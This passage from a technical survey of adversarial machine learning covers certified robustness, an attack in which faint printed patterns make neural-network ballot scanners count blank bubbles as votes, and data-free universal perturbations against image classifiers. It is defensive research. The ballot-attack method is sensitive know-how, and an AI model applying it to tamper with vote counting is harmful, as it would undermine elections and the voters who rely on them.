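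Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019, works for networks that are too large for this sort of analysis. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. Other random defences have mostly failed, but Croce and colleagues make an exception for this one because its guarantee can be proved.

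The proof rests on a simple picture. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and altering the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud by r. Suppose the classifier gives 99% of the copies the correct label. In the worst case, the region with that label ends in a flat boundary directly in the cloud's path. Since 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the centre of the cloud, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The correct label keeps its majority until the cloud has moved that far. In general, the certified L2 radius is

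R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the share of copies with the correct label and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.58 if p is 99%, 0.32 if it is 90% and only 0.06 if it is 60%. More noise stretches the radius but also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. Even if all of 1,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 99.3%, which limits the radius to 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to 3.81σ, so a hundred times as much computation raises it by only about 55%. The noise also has to be unpredictable, since an attacker who knew it in advance could design an input to fool the classifier on those particular copies.

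The size of the certified radius is the larger problem when an attacker can change every pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74. To certify that distance with p at 99%, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would obscure most of the picture. A more practical L2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about 2.3/255 to every feature. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, the same radius covers about a third of 1/255, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

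## Reading marks on paper ballots

In most of the United States, voters fill in bubbles on a paper ballot, and a scanner detects which bubbles are filled. Researchers have proposed using neural networks, which outperform simpler classifiers at this task. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examined what could happen if someone broke into the company that prints the ballots. The attacker would add a faint pattern to a blank bubble, so that the voter sees an empty bubble but the network counts a vote.

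The networks in the study had no defences. Standard gradient attacks still failed on several of them, even when the attacker could set every pixel to any value, because the networks were so confident that the computer rounded their gradients to zero.

### Would a vendor have to publish the weights?

Mahmood and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and trained weights. They base this assumption on VVSG 2.0, the voluntary guidelines that the US Election Assistance Commission adopted in 2021 for certifying voting systems. Under Requirement 1.1.6-G of *Requirements for VVSG 2.0*, a voting system must be able to report the thresholds it uses to detect marks. Manufacturers may not keep these specifications proprietary, because auditors have to understand what counts as a valid mark.

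The requirement might not oblige a vendor to publish a network's weights. It doesn't mention trained parameters, and the test for it in the EAC's *VVSG 2.0 Test Assertions Version 1.3* (2023) only checks that election officials can get a threshold report. For a simple scanner, the threshold is nearly the whole rule for reading a mark. VotingWorks' scanners, according to the vendor's technical document *Reliably Detectable Marks*, count a bubble as marked if the share of dark pixels in it exceeds a set level, 7% by default. An auditor couldn't work out from a single number how a network with 14 million weights treats a faint tick. A vendor who used such a network would have to disclose much more to serve the requirement's purpose. The weights are the obvious thing to disclose, but the EAC might accept less.

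The guidelines are also voluntary. The EAC (2025) reports that about 46% of states use them, while others require testing to federal standards or by a federally accredited laboratory.

The attack starts from a picture of a blank bubble and doesn't require the training images. Mahmood and colleagues used validation images, which they had kept out of training but which came from the same collection, so an outsider wouldn't normally have them. But the blank bubbles on a ballot are supposed to be identical, and whoever prints the ballots already has the artwork.

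### Four datasets and six classifiers

All the images in the study measure 40 × 50 pixels. The smaller greyscale dataset has 35,429 blank bubbles and 7,250 filled ones. The larger one adds 423,703 "swatches", computer-generated patches of noise close to the border between what an optical scanner reads as a mark and what it ignores. They stand in for the ticks, crosses and half-filled bubbles that real voters produce. An optical scanner labelled all the images. The study also has colour versions of both datasets, but Mahmood and colleagues concentrated on greyscale because colour made little difference to the classifiers' accuracy.

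The simplest of their six classifiers is a linear support vector machine (SVM). It multiplies each of the 2,000 pixels by a weight and adds a bias, so it has 2,001 parameters. The three convolutional networks are SimpleCNN (28,818 parameters), ResNet-20 (568,033), and VGG-16 (14.7 million). The last two, Twins and CaiT, are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. Each has more than 56 million parameters.

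When trained only on blank and filled bubbles, every classifier labelled at least 99.98% of such bubbles correctly, but none reached 80% accuracy on validation images that included swatches. Training on the larger dataset raised the five networks' accuracy to between 90.9% and 93.6%, but the SVM reached only 59.5%.

A real scanner has to deal with untidy marks, so only the networks trained on the larger dataset could plausibly be used, and most of them are easier to fool. When each pixel could change by up to 32/255, the best attack left SimpleCNN at 100% accuracy after training on the smaller dataset, but at 0% after training on the larger one. Mahmood and colleagues attribute this to the boundary between blank and filled, which moves when a network has to learn about marginal marks. VGG-16, however, was more robust when trained on the larger dataset.

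### Gradients that round to zero

Mahmood and colleagues first attacked the classifiers using Auto-PGD with the standard classification loss. They raised the budget as far as 255/255, which lets the attacker turn any image into any other. At that budget, SimpleCNN still labelled 50.0% of the altered images correctly, VGG-16 45.3% and ResNet-20 64.4%. A ResNet-20 trained on the smaller dataset labelled all of them correctly. Accuracy this high at a budget of 255/255 is a sign of gradient masking, and so is VGG-16's recovery to 45.3% after falling to 0% at 64/255.

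For a classifier with two classes, the gradient of the standard loss is

∇ₓL = p_other · (∇ₓz_other − ∇ₓz_correct)

where p_other is the probability the network gives the wrong class, and the z's are the two logits. The bracket contains the direction the attacker needs. If p_other rounds to zero, the whole gradient becomes zero and the direction is lost.

Two similar-looking swatches show how this happens. ResNet-20 correctly labelled both as marks. The first got logits of 49.218 and −48.582, a difference of 97.8, so the wrong class had a probability of e^(−97.8), or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The computer rounded this to zero because it is below 10⁻³⁸, roughly the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold at full precision. The second swatch got logits of 18.516 and −18.059, so the wrong class had a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. That is enough for the attack, because projected gradient descent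 with an L∞ budget uses only the sign of each derivative.

To measure how often the gradient was zero, Mahmood and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. For the models trained on the smaller dataset, the gradient at the first step was zero for all 1,000 bubbles on ResNet-20 and for all 500 filled ones on SimpleCNN. It was never zero on the SVM. Starting from a random point near the image doesn't reliably help, since the gradient can be zero there too.

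Graphics cards make the rounding worse by default, because they compute convolutions in a shorter number format to save time. Switching this format off makes training about ten times slower and doesn't solve the problem, which also occurs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Mahmood and colleagues did not test 64-bit arithmetic, which can represent numbers down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸. The first swatch's 3 × 10⁻⁴³ is well within its range. An attacker who has the parameters could probably recover many of the lost gradients by running the network at higher precision.

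Defensive distillation caused similar rounding by inflating the logits. Here ordinary training had the same effect, probably because the task is so easy. The standard loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so training keeps enlarging them long after the network labels every image correctly. Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe gradient masking in classifiers without a defence, although Carlini and Wagner had already encountered a milder form on an undefended MNIST network.

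### A loss for two classes

AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio copes with large logits but needs at least three classes. Mahmood and colleagues adapted it to two by dropping the denominator, which contains the third-largest logit:

loss = −(z_correct − z_other)

For the first swatch this is −97.8, which rounding doesn't affect. The gradient is ∇ₓz_other − ∇ₓz_correct, the bracket from the standard gradient without the vanishing factor in front. With two classes, the gradients of both losses have exactly the same direction, and the new loss only keeps the gradient from being multiplied by zero. Losing the denominator does little harm in an L∞ attack, since the sign of a derivative doesn't depend on its size.

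The table shows accuracy on 500 blank and 500 filled bubbles for the classifiers trained on the larger dataset.

| Classifier | Standard loss, 16/255 | Two-class loss, 16/255 | Standard loss, no limit | Two-class loss, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 49.2% | 49.5% | 45.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | 64.7% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |
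| Twins | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

With no limit, the two-class loss reduced every classifier's accuracy to zero. The SVM and CaiT, whose gradients had not vanished, each performed about the same under either loss, as expected from the algebra.

An accuracy of about 50% understates the threat, because blank bubbles are much easier to attack than filled ones. At 16/255, all six classifiers read every altered blank bubble as filled. This is the only error a ballot printer can cause, because voters fill in their bubbles after the ballots are printed. Larger networks were no safer, since Twins and ResNet-20 were the most vulnerable overall and SimpleCNN, the smallest, was among the most resistant.

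The masking mostly disappeared in a follow-up study by an overlapping team. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) trained new classifiers on synthetic ticks, crosses, scribbles and pen rests instead of swatches. With no limit on the changes, attacks using the standard loss now reduced ResNet-20's accuracy to 0% and CaiT's to 1.7%. The new ResNet-20, unlike the old one, was trained with a penalty on large weights, which may have kept its logits smaller. Developers can evidently create or remove the masking by accident, so it isn't reliable protection.

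### Printing and scanning weaken the attack

A laser printer prints only black dots and imitates grey by spacing them out, a technique called dithering. After printing and scanning, the bubbles were darker and noisier than the originals. This made the networks less accurate even without an attack, and SimpleCNN's accuracy fell from 100% to 75.0%. Mahmood and colleagues therefore put a second network in front of each classifier to remove the printing noise. They trained it on 10,000 pairs of bubbles from before and after printing, and it restored SimpleCNN's accuracy to 100%.

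They then printed altered blank bubbles on an office laser printer and scanned them. They considered changes of up to 8/255 to be invisible on screen and changes of up to 16/255 to be invisible on paper. The table gives the share of altered blank bubbles that each classifier labeled as filled.

| Classifier | On screen, 8/255 | On screen, 16/255 | Printed, 8/255 | Printed, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
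| SVM | 100% | 100% | 77.4% | 100% |
| SimpleCNN | 55.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 100% | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Twins | 100% | 100% | 15.8% | 15.6% |
| CaiT | 0% | 100% | 2.6% | 86.4% |

Printing stopped the attack completely on two networks and almost completely on a third. Some of the remaining successes are doubtful. The SVM misread 15.2% of printed blank bubbles that nobody had altered, which makes it too inaccurate for election use even without an attack. The error rate for Twins stayed at about 16% for every budget from 4/255 to 64/255, which suggests that something other than the attack's strength caused those errors. CaiT is the only clear case of an accurate network that a faint printed pattern fooled most of the time.

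The zeros don't prove that SimpleCNN and VGG-16 are safe, however. Mahmood and colleagues computed the patterns from the classifier's weights alone, without accounting for the printer, the scanner or the denoising network. Commercial offset printing would also add less noise than an office printer.

Kamal and colleagues tried other kinds of change on four classifiers, including attacks with an L1 budget, which limits the total change across all pixels. They printed 144,000 altered bubbles. L2 and L∞ attacks did best on screen, but on paper L1 attacks did best against all three networks and L2 attacks did best against the SVM. VGG-16 again read every bubble correctly after printed L∞ changes of 16/255, but its accuracy fell to 70.8% under the L1 attack. Kamal and colleagues could not explain the ranking. They measured how faithfully the printer reproduced each kind of pattern, and the most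 faithfully reproduced patterns were not the most effective.

They also asked six election security experts which changes were undetectable on paper, and used the most common answer across all classifiers as the budget for each attack. For CaiT, this makes undetectable attacks look much more successful than they would be. The L1 budget was 20, at which CaiT's accuracy was 50.1%, so it misread almost every blank bubble. But the pattern looks different for each classifier, and none of the six experts chose an L1 budget above 4 for CaiT. At 4, its accuracy was 74.6%, so it misread about half the blank bubbles if all its errors were on blank ones. For L∞ changes to CaiT, no expert went above 8/255, where its accuracy was 97.0%. Undetectable attacks on CaiT still seem possible at these smaller budgets.

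### How a 5% success rate could matter

An attack that works 5% of the time counts as a failure in most robustness tests, but it could change the result of an election, because the attacker only needs to shift the total by more than the margin.

If a scanner reads a blank bubble as filled, the effect depends on what the voter did. If the voter skipped the contest, the scanner records a false vote. If the voter chose the attacker's candidate, nothing changes. If the voter chose someone else, the ballot appears to have votes for two candidates, which is called an overvote. The scanner should return that ballot, and the voter can ask for a new one or submit it anyway, in which case it counts for neither candidate.

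Mahmood and colleagues illustrate this with a two-candidate contest that has a 2-point margin and in which 12% of voters make no choice, about the rate in Nevada's 2020 state legislative races. The vote shares they use don't add up to 100%, but the result is similar with shares of 45% and 43%. Suppose every ballot carries the pattern, the scanner misreads 10% of them, and 30% of the voters with an overvote submit it anyway:

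Trailing candidate: 43% + (12% × 0.1) = 44.2%

Leading candidate: 45% × (1 − 0.1 × 0.3) = 43.65%

The trailing candidate now wins by about half a point, even though the classifier read 90% of the altered bubbles correctly. If it misread 5% of them instead of 10%, the margin would shift by almost 1.3 points, which wouldn't overturn this contest but could overturn a closer one. Of the 776 state legislative races that Mahmood and colleagues counted in five battleground states in 2020, nine had margins within 1 point. A presidential race would be harder to change because almost everyone votes in it, leaving few blanks to turn into false votes.

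An attack with a 10% success rate would cause scanners to warn 4.5% of all voters that they had voted for two candidates when they had marked only one. The average Nevada legislative race had about 34,000 votes, so that would be roughly 1,500 people in one district. Mahmood and colleagues worry mainly about the smaller group whose replacement ballots would also fail, but the first round of warnings would surely attract attention. Voters would see these warnings only if election officials had turned them on, and the EAC requires only that officials be able to do so.

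Kamal and colleagues derive a general formula for the share of ballots an attacker would have to alter. It assumes that the scanner misreads every altered bubble and that officials discard every overvote, so it describes the worst case for the election.

### Scanners in use and paper audits

Neither study tested a commercial scanner. Mahmood and colleagues chose common types of network to cover a range of designs, and did not try to copy any vendor's system. They noted that no scanner had yet been certified to VVSG 2.0, so the vendors' methods under the new rules were not public. That was true when their preprint appeared in June 2025, but the EAC announced the first certification, for Verity Vanguard 1.0, in July, before they presented the work in October. By April 2026, Texas had become the sixth state to approve that system, according to its maker, Hart InterCivic.

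Vendors' published rules for reading marks are much simpler than a neural network. VotingWorks counts dark pixels, and so did the scanners described in Dominion Voting's *Dual Threshold Technology (Marginal Marks)*, which compared the count with an upper and a lower threshold. A change of 16/255 darkens a white pixel by only about 6% of its range, so the pixel probably wouldn't register as dark. To get past a 7% threshold, a printer would need to add something closer to a visible mark. The attack is therefore a reason for caution about adopting neural networks, but neither study provides evidence that it would work on the scanners in use today. Because scanners stay in service for many years, a vendor who introduced a vulnerable network could not quickly undo the mistake.

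Mahmood and colleagues want vendors to be more open about how their scanners interpret marks, and developers to build classifiers that judge marks more like people do. They don't recommend keeping the networks secret.

The best protection they describe is the paper ballot itself. The attack only works if the altered bubble looks empty to the voter, so it will also look empty to anyone who counts the ballots by hand. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result, and keep enlarging the sample until they have strong evidence that the reported winner is correct or have counted every ballot. Such an audit has a high chance of correcting a false outcome, whatever the attacker knows about the network. It doesn't reveal the cause, however, which Mahmood and colleagues warn can be difficult or even impossible to trace.

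## One perturbation for all images, built without any data

Almost every attack described so far starts from an input the attacker already has, such as a photograph, a malicious app or the artwork for a blank ballot bubble. An attacker who has the parameters but no images, and doesn't know which images the network will receive, can still try to build a universal perturbation. This is one fixed change that alters the network's answer when added to most images. The attacker computes it once, then adds it to each new image.

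### The original method and its 10,000 images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single small change could fool an image classifier on most photographs. If C(x) is the label that a network gives to image x, they wanted a perturbation δ with a high

fooling rate = P[ C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) ]

where the probability P is taken over natural images, and δ stays within a budget. A changed label isn't always a new error. GoogLeNet, one of the usual targets, labels about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so some of its changed labels belong to photographs it had already got wrong.

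Their algorithm starts with δ = 0 and works through a set of images:

1. Add the current δ to the next image. If the label changes, go on to another image.
2. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change that takes the image across the nearest boundary between classes, and add that to δ.
3. Pull δ back inside the budget.

The algorithm cycles through the images until δ fools the network on enough of them. A change made for one image usually helps with the others, though this isn't guaranteed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used ten training images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and let each pixel change by up to 10/255, a limit that most later work has kept. On 50,000 other photographs, the fooling rates for six networks ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%. Random noise of the same size changes only about 10% of labels.

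The method needs a fair number of images. With 500, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet was just over 30%. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) later achieved a rate above 60% with only 64 images by using the Jacobians of a network's hidden layers.

### Strong activations instead of changed labels

An attacker with no images has no labels to change, so the attack needs another goal. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) fed the perturbation itself into the network and adjusted it to make the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible. These layers slide small filters across an image, and each filter responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge or a texture. Building the perturbation took one to two minutes per network, compared with one to four hours for the original method.

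Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, developed the idea into a method named GD-UAP, which minimizes

−Σᵢ log ‖ℓᵢ(δ)‖₂, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ℓᵢ(δ) is the list of outputs of layer i when the input is δ, and ‖ℓᵢ(δ)‖₂ is its Euclidean length. Because of the minus sign, minimizing the expression makes the lengths large. The expression depends only on the parameters and the perturbation.

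The logarithms keep the attack from concentrating on one layer. Suppose two layers have lengths of 2 and 6, and the attacker can either raise both, to 4 and 7, or raise only the second, to 10. The plain sum is larger when only the second is raised (12 against 11). The sum of the logarithms grows with the product of the lengths, which is larger when both are raised (28 against 20).

The optimization starts from random noise and follows the gradient, clipping any pixel value that exceeds the budget. Most pixels soon reach this limit, and further steps have little effect. GD-UAP then halves the whole perturbation, which preserves the pattern and gives every pixel room to change again.

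Strong activations can produce wrong answers by outweighing the features of the image itself. Suppose a network's last layer receives three features that serve directly as its scores for "dog", "cat" and "safe". A photograph of a dog gives (5, 1, 0), and one of a cat gives (1, 5, 0). If the perturbation adds (1, 2, 8) to both, they become (6, 3, 8) and (2, 7, 8), and the network answers "safe" each time. The attacker didn't choose that label, but the perturbation happened to excite its feature most. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw something similar in real networks, which assigned most images to a few dominant labels when universal perturbations were added.

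Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu found that VGG-16's response to an image plus the perturbation was not the sum of its responses to each, which counts against explaining the attack by linearity. But the stronger the network's response to the perturbation alone, the more the perturbation disturbed its response to images. The disturbance also grew from layer to layer, and at the input to the last layer it was 87% as large as the original signal, compared with less than 0.1% for random noise.

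A real attack adds the perturbation to an image whose pixels range from 0 to 255, while the perturbation itself ranges only from −10 to 10. One version of GD-UAP therefore adds the perturbation to random noise with the mean and range of ordinary images. A parameters-only attacker would normally know this mean and range, because developers have to tell users how to scale images for the network.

GD-UAP doesn't use classes, so it also works on networks that don't produce labels. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu tried it on Monodepth, which learns to estimate the distance to each point in a photograph without distance labels. On clean images, one version of Monodepth got 82.9% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The perturbation reduced this to 46.0%, while random noise reduced it only to 82.7%. This supports the claim by Papernot and colleagues that the parameters are also enough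 to attack networks trained on unlabelled data.

### Making substitute images

An attacker can also keep the original goal and generate images to replace the missing ones. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) extracted images from the network's parameters by starting with random noise and changing it by gradient ascent to raise the logit of a chosen class. They used the logit rather than the probability because an optimizer can raise a class's probability just by lowering the logits of other classes, without adding any features of the chosen class to the image. While optimizing, they kept rotating, rescaling and cropping the image slightly so that the result wouldn't depend on exact pixel positions.

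They stopped optimizing each image when the network's confidence reached a level picked at random between 55% and 99%, to get a mixture of easy and difficult examples. The resulting "class impressions" show natural-looking patterns scattered over the picture in various orientations. They don't look like photographs, but an attack only needs the network to treat them like real images.

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu made ten for each ImageNet class and used them to train a second network, which turns a few random numbers into a perturbation. For an image x that the target network labels c, its main loss is

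−log(1 − p_c(x + δ))

where p_c is the probability of c. The loss is 4.6 when the target is still 99% confident of the original label and 0.1 when its confidence has dropped to 10%. Another term in the loss rewards variety, so that the second network learns to produce many different perturbations. The average fooling rate on six networks was 76.41%, compared with 56.58% for Fast Feature Fool. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* is a later version of the approach: *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) built universal perturbations for small classifiers of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images.

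Model inversion, which recovers inputs from a trained network, is slow for vision transformers, the patch-based networks that also appeared in the ballot study. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse Model Inversion* that most of this work was wasted on backgrounds. In one test, the patches showing the object reduced the classification loss from 10.78 to 0.12, while the background patches reduced it only to 10.69. At each of four points early in the process, their method discards the 30% of remaining patches that receive the least attention from the network, which made inversion 2.6 to 3.8 times faster.

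Hu and colleagues measured how well inverted images can replace real data, though they didn't use them for attacks. Compressing a network by storing its numbers less precisely requires sample images to estimate how large its activations usually get. The transformer DeiT-Base had 81.85% accuracy before compression. Afterwards it had 79.63% if the samples were inverted images and 14.72% if they were random noise. Inverted images evidently activate the network's internal layers much as real ones do.

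Substitute images can also be made without the parameters. Zhang (2021), in *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack*, used artificial jigsaw patterns. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses jigsaw patterns or random noise to build one perturbation that people can add to their pictures to stop AI tools from editing them.

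### Using the perturbation as a source of images

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, noticed that a universal perturbation already contains patterns that a network recognizes. A network named DenseNet-121 labelled one of their perturbations "safe", but it labelled pieces of the same perturbation "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". They built a method around this, PSP-UAP, that takes its substitute images from the perturbation while it is still under construction. Each round has five steps:

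1. Add the current perturbation to an image of random noise.
2. Cut out ten regions at random and enlarge each to full size.
3. Pick one kind of transformation at random and apply it to the crops. They can be rotated by up to 6 degrees, rescaled by a factor of 0.8 to 4, or cut into a 2 × 2 grid and shuffled.
4. Run the network on each crop with and without the perturbation, and give more weight to crops on which the perturbation makes little difference.
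5. Adjust the perturbation to strengthen the convolutional layers' activations on the weighted crops, then cut off any pixel that exceeds 10/255.

The transformations help only when applied to something recognizable. When Lee and colleagues applied them to plain noise in two older methods, the fooling rates fell.

The weight of a crop is 1 divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the perturbation changes the network's probabilities by a divergence of 2, the crop gets a weight of 0.5. If the divergence is only 0.1, the weight is 10. The published formula, however, puts the weight inside a logarithm:

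−Σ log( wₙ · ‖ℓᵢ‖₂ )

A fixed weight inside the logarithm only adds a constant, so it doesn't change the gradient. Lee and colleagues report that weighting generally improved their results, so their software presumably multiplies the logarithm by the weight instead.

### Fooling rates and the value of data

The table shows the fooling rates Lee and colleagues report for an attacker who has the target's own parameters. TRM-UAP (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) also uses no data, and PSP-UAP takes its training schedule from TRM-UAP. SGA-UAP, also from 2023, uses ImageNet's training images.

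| Method | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | 85.24% | 45.87% | 45.96% | 90.01% | 87.34% | 70.88% |
| Class impressions | 89.04% | 75.28% | 60.72% | 71.59% | 72.84% | 73.89% |
| Zhang's method | 91.07% | 87.57% | 65.35% | 89.48% | 86.81% | 84.05% |
| TRM-UAP | 93.53% | 85.32% | 67.46% | 94.30% | 91.35% | 86.39% |
| PSP-UAP | 91.77% | 81.43% | 85.65% | 96.26% | 94.65% | 89.95% |
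| SGA-UAP (with data) | 97.43% | 92.12% | 94.04% | 98.36% | 97.69% | 95.93% |

Small differences between the older methods mean little. The table's figures for class impressions match those published in 2018, but its figures for GD-UAP don't match the original results. GD-UAP's designers reported 63.08% on VGG-16 and 71.44% on GoogLeNet, while the table has 90.01% and 45.87%. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that researchers tested different trained copies of the same architectures. The improvement on ResNet-152 is too large to explain this way. PSP-UAP reached 85.65%, while GD-UAP reached 45.96% in the table and 37.3% in its designers' tests.

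The best data-free method in the table produces a perturbation that fails on about 10% of images, compared with about 4% for SGA-UAP, which uses the training data. The difference is about 6 percentage points overall, 2 on VGG-16 and almost 11 on GoogLeNet.

That comparison involves two different algorithms, but Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu ran a single algorithm, GD-UAP, with different amounts of information. Its average fooling rate on six networks was 57.6% with only the parameters, 69.2% with noise that had the mean and range of real images, and 81.3% with real training images. Knowing the mean and range gave about half the benefit of having the images.

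A method designed for real data can do worse with the wrong kind of images than a data-free method does with none. When Mopuri and Garg gave the original algorithm photographs of scenes instead of ImageNet pictures, its fooling rate on GoogLeNet was 28.17%, while Fast Feature Fool reached 56.44% without any images. With random noise in place of photographs, the original algorithm's rate was 10.56%, hardly better than adding noise to the images.

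Using training data can also make a perturbation too specific to the network it was made for. Lee and colleagues tested each perturbation on the other four networks in the table. PSP-UAP's average fooling rate on these was 70.4%, compared with 63.9% for SGA-UAP. So an attacker who has one network's parameters but wants to fool a different network may do better without the data, at least with these two methods.

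### Where real images still come in

None of the data-free methods uses real images to compute gradients, but some use them to decide when to stop or which perturbation to keep. Mopuri and Garg tested their perturbations on 1,000 held-out images to choose which version to keep. GD-UAP stops when its fooling rate levels off on 1,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, a different collection that also shows everyday objects. For Monodepth, which was trained on street scenes, GD-UAP used general photographs of places. Pictures from other collections, which anyone can download, thus seem good enough for deciding when to stop.

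PSP-UAP also checks its fooling rate at intervals and stops after several checks without improvement, but Lee and colleagues don't say which images they used for these checks. They chose the number of crops and the ranges for the transformations using 1,000 ImageNet training images. They also tuned two settings separately for each network. The first is the temperature of the softmax used to compare probabilities, though fixing it at 4 for every network would lower the average fooling rate only from 89.95% to 89.5%. The second is the share of convolutional layers included in the loss, which ranges from 55% to 100% for the five networks in the table.

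A strict parameters-only attacker could not tune anything on the target's training images, but could choose the settings on a public network with public photographs and reuse them. This would probably weaken the attack only slightly if the target also classifies photographs. The effect is less certain for medical scans or ballot bubbles, because almost all of these tests used networks trained on ordinary photographs.

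### Newer networks and defences

The five networks in the table date from 2012 to 2015. Lee and colleagues also tested newer ones. PSP-UAP fooled MobileNet-v3, a 2019 design for phones, on 90.39% of images, and ConvNeXt-B, a large convolutional network from 2022, on 86.57%. But it fooled DeiT3, a vision transformer also from 2022, on only 9.54%, about the same rate as random noise on the older networks. TRM-UAP's rate on DeiT3 was even lower, at 6.73%.

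Lee and colleagues point out that both methods were designed for convolutional networks. They suspect that universal attacks that use data are also weak against transformers, but they didn't test one. The gradient attacks on Twins in the ballot study showed that transformers are still vulnerable to an attacker who has an image to work on.

There is little evidence on adversarially trained networks. Perturbations made on ResNet-152 changed 19.8% and 13.1% of the labels given by two such networks, but an attacker with their parameters would build a perturbation for them directly. There is good reason to expect these networks to resist it. An attacker who can tailor a perturbation to each image could also choose the universal one, so a universal perturbation can't do more damage than the worst tailored attack within the same budget. Comparisons with RobustBench must also account for the budget,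 because 10/255 is 2.5 times the 4/255 that the leaderboard uses for ImageNet. PSP-UAP's fooling rate on ResNet-50 fell from 94.88% at 16/255 to 77.60% at 10/255 and 66.41% at 8/255.

Training against a fixed supply of universal perturbations helps less. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the VGG-F network on images that contained ten of them, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling rate dropped from 93.7% to 76.2%, but it was 80.0% after they repeated both steps. Similarly, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu found that retraining GoogLeNet lowered the success of their existing attack from 75.28% to 62.51%, but updating the attack raised it to 68.72%.

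Cleaning the image can remove much of a universal perturbation, but it also lowers accuracy. On GoogLeNet, strong JPEG compression lowered GD-UAP's fooling rate from 71.44% to 41.84% and the network's accuracy on clean images from 69.74% to 64.16%. A filter that smooths textures but keeps edges lowered the fooling rate to 21.50% and accuracy to 60.28%. A defence trained specifically on perturbations from the original algorithm cut their fooling rate from 78.5% to 21.35%, but GD-UAP still fooled the network 46.60% of the time. None of these perturbations was designed to get past a defence. Athalye and colleagues had already shown how to compute gradients through JPEG compression, so an attacker who knew about the defence could probably regain some of the lost fooling rate.

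### Why the parameters can stand in for data

One explanation, which Ilyas and colleagues argued for in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), is that networks rely on patterns that predict an image's class, although people don't notice them and a small change can fake them. To test this, they altered images slightly so that a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new training set looked mislabelled to a person, but the new network still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

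If this is right, training stores the fragile patterns in the parameters, and an attacker can extract them without the data. Class impressions and the "brain coral" in the perturbation fit this well. So does a finding in *Texture Re-scalable* (2024) that universal perturbations fool networks more often when they repeat a small, class-specific texture across the image.

Other results suggest that the patterns needn't have much to do with classes. Fast Feature Fool and GD-UAP optimize only for strong activations, and Zhang found that simple repeating patterns could fool networks without any optimization. Mopuri and Garg also tested perturbations made for ImageNet networks on networks with the same architecture that were trained to recognize scenes. For VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the fooling rates of perturbations made without data changed by only 4 and 6 points, compared with 19 and 25 points for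 perturbations made with ImageNet data. The attack without data therefore seems to exploit filters that a network would learn from almost any large collection of photographs. Attacks with data probably exploit both these filters and patterns specific to the dataset.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation. For many photographs, they computed the direction of the shortest path across the nearest class boundary. If these directions were unrelated, a universal perturbation would need to be about as large as random noise that fools the network, which has an L2 length of around 20,000 on their pixel scale. Their universal perturbation had a length of 2,000. The directions lay mostly in a small part of the space of possible changes. A random perturbation built from the 100 most important directions fooled 38% of new images, while ordinary random noise of the same length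 fooled 10%. This explains why a few images can be enough to find a universal perturbation, but not why the directions line up.

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, trace the weakness to a network's linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights. Such a layer stretches changes in some directions much more than in others. If each of three layers triples a change in one direction and halves a change in another, the first ends up 27 times as large and the second one-eighth as large. An attacker needs only a layer's weights to find the directions it stretches most. Yan and Tian's attack used no images, and its success rate fell by only 4% when the attacker knew half of the linear layers.

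Stretching in one network's layers can't by itself explain why the same perturbation fools other networks with different weights. The networks would also have to stretch similar patterns, which is plausible if they were all trained on photographs. The linear-layer explanation is then similar to the one based on fragile features, and the two differ mainly on how informative the patterns are about the classes.

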